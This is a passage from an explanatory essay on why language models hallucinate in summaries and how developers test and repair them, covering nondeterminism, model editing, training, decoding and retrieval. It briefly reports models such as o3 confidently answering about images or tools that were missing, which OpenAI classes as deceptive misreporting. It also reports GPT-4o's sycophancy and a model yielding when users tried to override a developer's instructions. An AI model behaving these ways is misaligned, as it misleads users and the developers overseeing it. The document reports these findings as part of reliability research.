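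A developer may not need to find a separate fault that causes hallucinations. A thermometer also produces right and wrong readings by one process, and its maker can improve it with better materials or a corrected scale. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth, so the indifference that Hicks and colleagues describe doesn't by itself make a device unreliable. Von Csefalvay's *Just noise in the neurons* similarly compares a model's false statement to a statistical formula that misses the correct value, and says the word for both is "wrong".

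OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such an improvement. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT traffic, the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. Both models write one token at a time. The grader was a language model that agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI says it tended to catch errors that people missed. The figures cover factual errors in general, and GPT-5 still did fairly badly on Vectara's summaries.

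A cheap thermometer may be a degree out, and its maker can print that margin on the box, but no margin can express how far a summary is from the truth when it invents a hospital. The maker can also check a thermometer at 0°C and 100°C and have good reason to trust it at 50°C, whereas a summariser that handles two reports correctly may fail on a third that seems no harder.

### Getting the same error twice

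Debugging usually starts with reproducing the fault. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot's summary of a report gave the fall in pain scores as 21%, but when the developer submits the same report, the summary gives 12%. Outputs can differ like this when the software draws tokens at random, and even at a temperature of 0, when it always takes the most probable token.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces most of this variation to the way computers add. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer may calculate

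$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register beside $10^{20}$, so it disappears.

Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one, which usually changes the results only slightly. But if two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a slight change can affect which one ranks higher. The rest of the text depends on that token, so a summary can depend partly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

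Thinking Machines argues that differences in a model's generated text rarely come from the unpredictable order in which a chip's processors finish their work, although engineers often blame this. Its reason is that an identical batch gives an identical result.

The company tested the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. But if a model writing a summary gave "12" and "21" almost the same probability, the same effect could determine which one appears.

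When the engineers made the order of the additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. A company that wanted to reproduce the exact output behind a complaint would probably have to run the slower version all the time, because a replay on it might not match what the faster version had written. The company would also have to save the full prompt, the model version and any random numbers the software used.

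Developers often don't need an exact replay, because they can generate the summary many times and count the errors. If errors appear in 2% of attempts, 149 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Programmers handle intermittent faults in ordinary software in much the same way.

### Looking for the faulty line

Suppose an ordinary reporting program prints 21% because it reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet. A programmer can pause the program at each line, see where the wrong number appears, and find the instruction that selects the column.

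A language model's code does the same kind of arithmetic for every token, so a programmer who pauses it sees only thousands of unlabelled numbers. The preference for "21" comes from the weights, which no programmer wrote. Researchers have linked some attention heads, neurons and circuits to fabrication, but these links rarely explain why a particular summary contains a particular false sentence.

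Changing the input can be more informative. A developer could replace 12% with 34% throughout the report and generate a few hundred summaries. If many of them say 43%, the model is probably swapping digits. If they all say 34%, the error may be specific to the original figure, perhaps because a famous trial of a similar drug found a fall of 21%. With a long document, the developer could delete one section at a time and see which deletion removes the error.

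These experiments can identify the circumstances in which the model fails, which may be enough to write a better instruction or avoid a troublesome document format, but they don't identify a line of code to correct.

### Correcting one fault without causing another

Once a programmer corrects the column number in the reporting program, any part that doesn't use that number works as before. A model's weights aren't separated in this way, because the ones that help produce "21" also help write correct summaries, poems and computer code. Researchers have experimented with changing small sets of weights, but companies mostly correct a model's behaviour with further training.

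OpenAI, for example, reduced sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, without having to find a line of code that caused it. When an update to GPT-4o proved too sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI withdrew that version and changed the standing instructions for the one that remained. OpenAI's system card says that such instructions are easy to change but have less effect than post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

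The same system card has examples of new models doing worse than older ones. GPT-5's faster version, gpt-5-main, produced significantly more prohibited content than GPT-4o on tests about threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI described the sexual content as low in severity. The new model was also worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

GPT-5 was a new model with many changes, so these results can't show that an attempt to reduce hallucinations caused the damage. Ordinary software updates can also break things, but programmers can compare the old and new code line by line. Comparing two models' weights would show billions of differences but not which ones mattered. Developers therefore have to test the new model on everything they care about, including tasks they didn't mean to change.

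### How many tests would be enough?

As with the statements in a summary, the chance of $n$ correct summaries in a row is $(1-p)^n$ if each has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong. For a tester to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free summaries needed |
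|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

If one error turns up, the tester needs about 4,700 summaries with no second error to support the claim of less than one failure in 1,000.

Generating 3,000 summaries is easy, but comparing each one with its source would take a person about 500 hours at ten minutes per summary. An automatic checker would be faster, but its own mistakes could easily outnumber the summariser's. The detector in the hospital study disagreed with physicians on about 3% of statements. With 60 statements per summary, that would be nearly two disagreements per summary on average, far too many to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000.

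A test result would apply only to documents like those in the test, and it may no longer hold after the model's weights or standing instructions change.

Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone can test. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible input pairs. But a programmer can read the code, see that it treats 12 and 13 alike, and choose a few tests that cover many cases. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights this way, so a correct summary of one trial report is much weaker evidence that the next summary will be correct.

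### When the document never arrives

Some false summaries have causes that a programmer can find and fix. Before a chatbot summarises a PDF, other software uploads the file, extracts its text and fits the text into the prompt. A scanned page is a picture, so the software also has to recognise the letters in it. The table shows how these steps could go wrong with a 200-page version of the drug-trial report.

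| Fault | What the model receives | Possible result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upload fails, or the software extracts no text | Only the user's request and perhaps a file name | An invented trial with plausible figures | Stop and tell the user that there is no text |
| The document is too long | The first 120 pages | No mention of the call for larger trials on page 198 | Warn the user, or summarise the report in parts |
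| Text recognition misreads a figure | "72%" instead of "12%" | "Pain scores fell by 72%" | Compare doubtful characters with the page image |

The summary with the misread figure matches the text in the prompt but not the page, so training the model to follow its source more closely wouldn't help. Developers can distinguish these faults from the model's own mistakes by saving the exact text the model received and comparing it with the original document. Once they know the cause, ordinary debugging works well. They can reproduce the fault with the same file, correct the software without changing the weights, and keep the file as a test for future versions.

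A failed upload leads to a false summary only if the model writes one without the file. OpenAI tested for this tendency by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The system card, which also reports this test, classifies such responses as deceptive because they misrepresent what the model has done.

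| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that need web browsing, with the browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |

To get these results, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI made the tasks impossible by disabling tools, making them return error codes, or removing important content from users' requests. The large improvement suggests that training can reduce a model's tendency to invent, but some of the tests closely resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, the share GPT-5 correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

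Both models are now more than a year old, and the tests used missing images and tools instead of missing reports. For an empty file, a check in the upload software would be better than either model, because it can stop the request every time. The model's training matters more when the check can't detect the problem, for example when a website returns a login page instead of the article.

### Apple's news alerts

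Apple faced several of these problems in public. Its notification summaries, part of its Apple Intelligence set of AI features, condense alerts from the same app into one sentence. In December 2024, some iPhone users received a summary with the BBC's logo and the false news that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself.

Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) gives two more examples that carried the BBC's logo. One summary announced before the world darts final that Luke Littler had won it, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to Willison (2024), the feature also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested".

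Apple first responded to the BBC's December complaint in January, when it promised an update that would make clearer which notifications were summaries (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion*, 2025). Six Colors (2025), a website about Apple, objected that a label wouldn't address the underlying problem. It wanted Apple to change how the feature handled unrelated items, and perhaps later to summarise full articles instead of headlines, which are already summaries. Kowatek's *Apple will update iOS notification summaries after BBC headline mistake*, a repost of a press report, argued instead that Apple "cannot simply fix these summaries with a software update" and could only explain the risks to users or remove the feature.

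Six Colors had the better argument. A headline gives the model very little context, and combining several unrelated headlines into one sentence makes them easier to confuse. Apple chose that design and could change it with an update, which might well reduce errors but couldn't guarantee that every summary would be right.

In mid-January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No finite number of tests can show zero risk, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ tests without an error, and $3/p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Jonathan Bright of Britain's Alan Turing Institute told the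 BBC that, apart from human oversight, firms had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never hallucinate. Such oversight is hard to add to a feature that summarises alerts on each person's phone.

The summaries returned in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple said it had improved them to address issues that could cause confusion with headlines. Many of the visible changes were labels and controls. Users could report a faulty summary and choose which categories of app to include. News summaries appeared in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information.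 SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* reports that the finished version of iOS 26 kept the warning.

There is little evidence that the summaries themselves improved. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics tested Apple's on-device model on 900 ambiguous social situations. The model invented an association in 15% of cases, while a Google model about a third of its size did so in 6%. Apple's model has only about three billion weights, but this comparison suggests that size wasn't the main problem. The researchers deliberately used ambiguous text, so the 15% isn't an error rate for news alerts.

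A reviewer at 9to5Mac used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, but couldn't recall any in the months after the feature returned. If errors had continued at that rate, the chance of none in eight weeks would have been about one in 3,000, so the summaries he received probably got better. TechRadar's *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26* still reported occasional errors and, more often, missing details. Its reviewer kept reading the original messages too, which took longer than reading the messages alone. But someone who reads only the summaries is unlikely to notice when they are wrong.

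## What happens when developers try to correct the model itself?

Besides adding labels and warnings, as Apple did, developers can change the model itself. The most precise way is to rewrite a single fact in its weights, which researchers call model editing. It is the nearest equivalent to correcting a wrong figure in a payroll program's tax table.

### Rewriting one fact

ROME, a method from 2022, first looks for where a model stores a fact. Its developers scrambled the model's internal activity for the subject of a question, such as a footballer's name. They then restored the original activity one piece at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network helped most.

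A feed-forward layer adds up its neurons' contributions, $\sum_i m_i v_i$. Collect the strengths $m_i$ in a list $k$ and the contributions $v_i$ in a table of weights $W$, and the output is $Wk$. Suppose that $k$ is the pattern the footballer's name produces and $z$ is an output that would make the model name his new team. ROME replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(z - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k},$$

where $u$ is a list of numbers that depends on $k$ and on the patterns that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $z$. For any other pattern $k'$, the output moves by $z - Wk$ times the fraction $u^\top k' / u^\top k$. ROME chooses $u$ to keep this fraction small for ordinary text, but it is rarely zero, because different facts use many of the same neurons. MEMIT, a later version, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

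If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts like these. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy on the related questions ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the method and model.

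The researchers got better results by leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, this method scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

Many earlier tests had a more basic flaw because the models already knew many of the answers. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 47% of the questions in one popular test. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore used only questions that each model had answered wrongly. For example, a model might name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist after Jakub Pachocki had taken over. The fine-tuning method FT-M had scored nearly 100% on the older tests, but it corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the three models.

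The researchers also asked questions that required the corrected fact as one step, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. Most of the editing methods made the models worse at answering these questions.

### Edits in realistic use

The older tests also made editing look easier than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods corrected 38.5% of a model's errors on ordinary questions, while earlier tests had suggested roughly 96%. Those tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens each time it predicted a new one, as in training, and cut the answer off at the right length. A deployed model has to continue from its own tokens and decide when to stop.

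Edited models often keep generating text after they have given the correct answer. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. With ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, 95% of answers were right when the researchers cut them off at the correct length, but only 48% were right when the model ended them itself. Adding instructions to the prompt narrowed the gap, with 78% right when cut off and 56% when the model ended them. A model has many more chances to make a mistake after the edited fact in a summary than in a two-word answer.

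Developers would also need to make many corrections, usually one after another. After 1,000 successive edits, the success rate in the same study averaged about 9%, mostly because of FT-M. ROME's rate was 0.1% on all three models.

An edit that appears successful may not have replaced the old fact. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models to choose between the old and new answers. In one example, the model answered an open question with the new answer, "DC Universe", but chose the old one, "New Gods", when offered both. This happened often enough for the researchers to conclude that ordinary tests greatly overestimate how well editing works. They infer that the old memory survives. Another possibility is that the edit tied the new answer to only one way of asking the question, which would be no better for a user.

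### What many edits do to everything else

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A layer's activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activity by $c$ in a direction where its typical size is $s$, the relative change is

$$R = \frac{|c|}{s}.$$

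A shift of 0.01 is negligible where activity is typically around 10, but it is ten times the usual level where activity is typically 0.001. Repeated edits can add up, and the directions start to change.

The theory doesn't show that the weak directions matter to the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues call it a falsifiable hypothesis. They found that larger relative changes went with less successful editing for MEMIT and ROME, but found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect unrelated knowledge.

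Other 2026 papers disagree about how much of the damage can be avoided. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. *ManiEdit* (2026) and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each introduce a method meant to prevent the collapse.

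| Test | Method | Edits | General ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | ROME | 100 | Reasoning accuracy near zero |
| Ren and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 100 | Almost unchanged |
| Anand | AlphaEdit, on Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | MMLU 27.5%, down from 62.8% |
| Anand | MEMIT, on Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | MMLU 60.5%, down from 62.8% |
| Anand | MEMIT, on Mistral 7B | 1,000 | MMLU 24.3%, no better than guessing |
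| *ManiEdit* | Its own method | 500 | Close to the original |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own method, REVIVE | Up to 20,000 | "Substantially" preserved |

The methods' own developers reported the two most encouraging results, and earlier claims of near-perfect editing failed in realistic tests. AlphaEdit did no harm in one study, but it ruined a different model in another study that made ten times as many edits. In Anand's ruined models, the edits still tested as 100% successful, so a developer who checked only the edited facts wouldn't have noticed the damage.

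In Anand's most relevant result for summaries, 1,000 cautious edits made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, left Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score unchanged. But the model became worse at determining when to rely on a document over its own memory, even for facts that nobody had edited. When each question came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Editing with MEMIT instead reduced it to 45%.

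The LoRA edits made the model more likely to answer from memory, while the MEMIT edits made it more likely to follow the document. A summariser is supposed to report its source even when it conflicts with the model's memory, so the LoRA result looks more dangerous for summaries, though Anand didn't test any. The study is also a single-author preprint that tested small models on an unusually difficult set of documents.

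Even a perfect tool for editing the model's stored facts would help with only some of the errors in the drug-trial summaries. It could correct a wrong launch date that the model had memorised, but not "21%", because the right figure was in the prompt and there was no false stored fact to rewrite.

### Teaching missing facts

Further training, or fine-tuning, is a less precise way to add missing facts to a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which of many factual questions a Google model could already answer correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized sets of questions, varying the share that the original model could not answer correctly.

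The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of this harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

This probably happens because these examples teach the model a habit as well as a fact. Each one pairs a question the model can't answer with a confident answer, so it learns to produce confident answers when it has nothing to base them on. XSum's training summaries probably taught older summarisers a similar habit.

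*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) supports this account. Models tended to answer unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their fine-tuning data. When the answer in those examples was "I don't know", the models learned to give that answer. The developer therefore has to identify which examples are unfamiliar to the model, which is hard to do for a large collection of summaries.

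### Training on pairs of summaries

Preference training can target faithfulness directly. The developer pairs two summaries of the same document, a faithful one $y^+$ and an unfaithful one $y^-$, and trains the model to favour the first. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

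Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to $\pi_0$.

Suppose the two summaries are "Pain scores fell by 12%" and "Pain scores fell by 21%". The probabilities of the first four words are the same in both, so they cancel, and the training acts only on the figure. This is much more specific than one score for a whole summary. But the formula depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two summaries, so training can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the likelihood of the unfaithful one falls further.

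People can label the pairs, which is slow, or an automatic checker can score several summaries and select the best and worst. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) avoids both methods. It creates each unfaithful summary by taking some tokens from a fine-tuned model and others from a model that isn't given the source. The result is fluent but partly invented, much like a real hallucination. The paper reports that training against these summaries made outputs more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning did, in both automatic and human evaluations.

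The training pairs also limit what the model learns. If every unfaithful example contains an invented detail, training may not discourage sentences like "The drug reduces pain", whose only error is omitting the trial's limits. If a checker accepts such sentences, training on its scores would reward them. Selecting for faithfulness alone may also produce shorter summaries that copy more of the source, because those are the easiest to get right.

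### Giving the source more weight

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change how the software chooses each token. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice at every step, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. Write $d$ for the source and $x$ for the rest of the prompt. The new probability of a token is proportional to

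$$\pi(y_j \mid d, x, y_{<j}) \left(\frac{\pi(y_j \mid d, x, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fraction is large for tokens that the source makes more likely, and $\alpha$ determines how much weight the fraction gets. At $\alpha = 0$, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the summary so far is "Pain scores fell by" and the model gives "21" a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, perhaps because a famous trial of a similar drug reported that figure. The table uses invented probabilities for three possible tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

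| Next token | With the report | Without the report | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 40% | 5% | 69% |
| "21" | 45% | 50% | 26% |
| "15" | 15% | 45% | 5% |

The report made "12" eight times more likely, so the method favours it. But suppose that "21" came from misreading the report, and that without the report its probability was only 5%, with "15" at 90%. The report would then have made "21" nine times more likely, and the method would raise its probability from 45% to 53%. The method corrects for a model relying too much on its memory, but it can make a misreading more likely.

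Shi and colleagues reported a 14.3% improvement in factual-consistency scores for LLaMA's summaries. AdaCAD, which failed to improve the last fifth of Llama's long summaries, uses the same idea but adjusts $\alpha$ at each step. Running the model twice takes more computing, and a large $\alpha$ can penalise ordinary words just because they would be likely without the source document.

### Changing the instructions

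The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025), a pilot study, compared seven prompts. Six models used each prompt to summarise the abstracts of eight papers on yeast, which gave 336 summaries. The plainest prompt was "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. Others asked for a concise abstract, specified its sections, or repeated one or two of the original abstract's sentences at the end.

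The researchers used six automatic measures to score how closely each summary's words and meaning matched the abstract. The average score was 0.545 for the plain prompt and 0.505 for the one that asked for a concise abstract. Repeating two key sentences raised it to 0.632, but repeating two random ones raised it to 0.680. If repetition worked by drawing attention to the important findings, the key sentences should have done better. Perhaps the extra text led the models to copy more or write more.

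These scores are a poor guide to hallucination. The incorrect sentence "Pain scores fell by 21% among 120 adults who took the drug for eight weeks" shares 14 of its 15 words with the correct one, so it would score almost as well. Returning the whole abstract unchanged would score best. Asking for a concise summary reduces the overlap, which may be why that prompt scored worst. The pilot shows that prompts change how closely models keep to a source's wording. It doesn't show whether prompts reduce errors, because nobody checked the summaries by hand.

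Singha Roy and colleagues reduced overstated conclusions with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy backfired. It therefore seems better to target a specific fault, for example by asking for the number of participants and the length of the trial.

### Do newer models know more or guess less?

Each new generation of models combines many of these repairs with more data and computing, but newer models don't always do better on closed-book tests, which are factual questions asked without any documents supplied. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its set of questions about people.

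| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. In that case, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but was also much more likely to guess. The smaller o4-mini answered fewer correctly but still attempted most of the questions.

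The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published allow a similar comparison for later models. The last column of this table is the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
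| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |

GPT-5-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini because it abstained more often, not because it answered more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates. Gemini answered most of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on nearly all the rest, while Claude answered far fewer correctly but often declined to answer the others.

AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this willingness to guess. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right:

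$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{no answer}}.$$

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, so it gave false answers to about 41% of all the questions, not 88% as people often assume. The same formula gives about 97% for both Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini on the SimpleQA table, although o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. The rate is useful for judging whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, but not for estimating how often a user will get a wrong answer.

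The companies have since released newer models, so these figures don't measure how often a current chatbot is wrong in late 2026. They do show that a model's error rate can fall because it knows more, abstains more often, or both, and that developers can increase one while reducing the other.

Neither necessarily improves a summary. A model trained on more facts has more material to add from memory, and one that readily declines trivia questions may still confidently misstate what a report says. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly of the five models in the SimpleQA table, yet it did badly on Vectara's articles, where the prompt contained everything it needed.

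## How many errors do retrieval, quotation and checking remove?

Many companies build products on a language model they don't own, so they can't retrain it. They can still choose what text goes into the prompt and check the output before anyone reads it.

### Fetching the text first

In retrieval, software finds relevant text and puts it in the prompt before the model answers. If a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot how well the pain drug worked, a typical system does this:

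1. In advance, it splits the hospital's library into passages of a few hundred words. A small neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings.
2. It converts the doctor's question into a list $q$ in the same way and compares it with the list $d$ for each passage. The usual measure is $\cos(q,d) = q \cdot d \,/\, (\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert)$, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.
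3. It puts the five or ten closest passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes its answer.

Retrieval puts the 12% in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall it from its weights, but the model can still misread it. The search might also find the passage with the 12% and miss the one about the two withdrawals, because that passage doesn't mention how well the drug worked. An answer based on the first passage would then be faithful to everything the model received and still mislead the doctor.

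This kind of search suits questions better than summaries, because the request "Summarise this report" doesn't resemble any particular passage. If the whole report fits in the prompt, including all of it is usually better.

The *TruthRL* experiments by Wei and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because they tested Llama 3.1 8B with and without retrieved documents.

| Version of the model | Documents retrieved? | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
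|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Original | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

For the original model, retrieval added correct answers but didn't reduce wrong ones. The model abstained less often when it had documents, and some of the extra answers were wrong. Retrieval helped much more when training had also rewarded the model for abstaining. The model was small and the questions were short, so a leading chatbot may well benefit more, but the result is a good reason not to assume that retrieval reduces errors by itself.

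The kind of error also changes with retrieval. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often ignore retrieved text and contradict it, whereas errors in summaries are more often subtle distortions of the source. Readers may also be less suspicious of answers based on retrieval, because these usually come with citations. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) makes this point about systems that cite YouTube videos, where the citation gives a claim authority whether or not the video supports it.

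### Copying instead of writing

In a stricter design, the software numbers the sentences in the source, the model outputs only the numbers of the important ones, and the software copies those sentences into the summary. This prevents both the "21%" and Northfield General Hospital errors. In a looser version, the model writes freely, but the software searches the source for the exact words of every quotation. That would have caught Perplexity's change from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

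A program that copies whole sentences would have to return the entire four-sentence trial report to include the 120 adults, the 12% fall, the withdrawals and the call for larger trials. An abstractive summary fits all of that into one sentence. Copying works even less well with several sources. If three trials reached different results, the reports may not contain a sentence about the disagreement.

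A copied sentence can also mislead when it is taken out of context. For example, a report might say, "Earlier work found that the drug halves pain. We could not reproduce this." A summary that quoted only the first sentence would reverse the report's meaning but still pass an exact-match search.

Wang and colleagues tried a compromise in August 2026. Their system has a model write several summaries of the same document, then splits them into sentences and builds a new summary from the best ones. Each candidate sentence $i$ gets a score $u_i$, which combines how much important content it covers with how well the source seems to support it. Each pair of sentences gets a score $R_{ij}$ for how much they repeat each other. In the simplest version, the software picks the set of sentences $A$ that maximises

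$$\sum_{i \in A} u_i \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in A}} R_{ij},$$

with no more than $B$ sentences in the set. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for repetition. The software then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble, and doesn't rewrite them, since rewriting could introduce new errors.

The next table gives five automatic faithfulness scores for Llama 3 8B's summaries of groups of news articles. The version with selection uses a formula that also favours good, varied sentences.

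| Score | Llama alone | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| AlignScore | 59.0 | 72.6 |
| MiniCheck | 60.5 | 83.2 |
| FaithLens | 68.5 | 95.1 |
| FactKB | 91.0 | 98.3 |

All five scores rose, but their starting values for the same summaries ranged from 38 to 91, so none can be read as the percentage of summaries that are correct. The software also used an automatic support score to choose the sentences, which makes higher automatic scores less surprising. I find the blind human evaluation more convincing.

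People preferred the selected summaries more often and rated them higher for factual consistency, relevance, clarity and conciseness, but slightly lower for coherence. The selected summaries shared less wording with human-written ones.

A model generates these sentences rather than copying them from the source, so they can still be wrong. The software also adds sentences until it reaches its limit or runs out of candidates. If the limit were five and only four candidates were well supported, it would add a doubtful fifth.

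### How a checker works

A checker is a program that tests whether a source supports a statement. Most good checkers work in three steps, illustrated here with a faulty summary: "In a trial of 120 adults at Northfield General Hospital, pain scores fell by 21% in eight weeks."

| Statement | Closest passage in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial included 120 adults | "120 adults with chronic pain" | Supported |
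| It took place at Northfield General Hospital | None | Unsupported |
| Pain scores fell by 21% | "had fallen by 12%" | Contradicted |
| It lasted eight weeks | "For eight weeks" | Supported |

First, the program splits the summary into statements. Then it finds the passage relevant to each one, or uses the whole source if it is short. Finally, a model estimates the probability that the source supports the statement. Si and colleagues count a statement as faithful if a general reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc".

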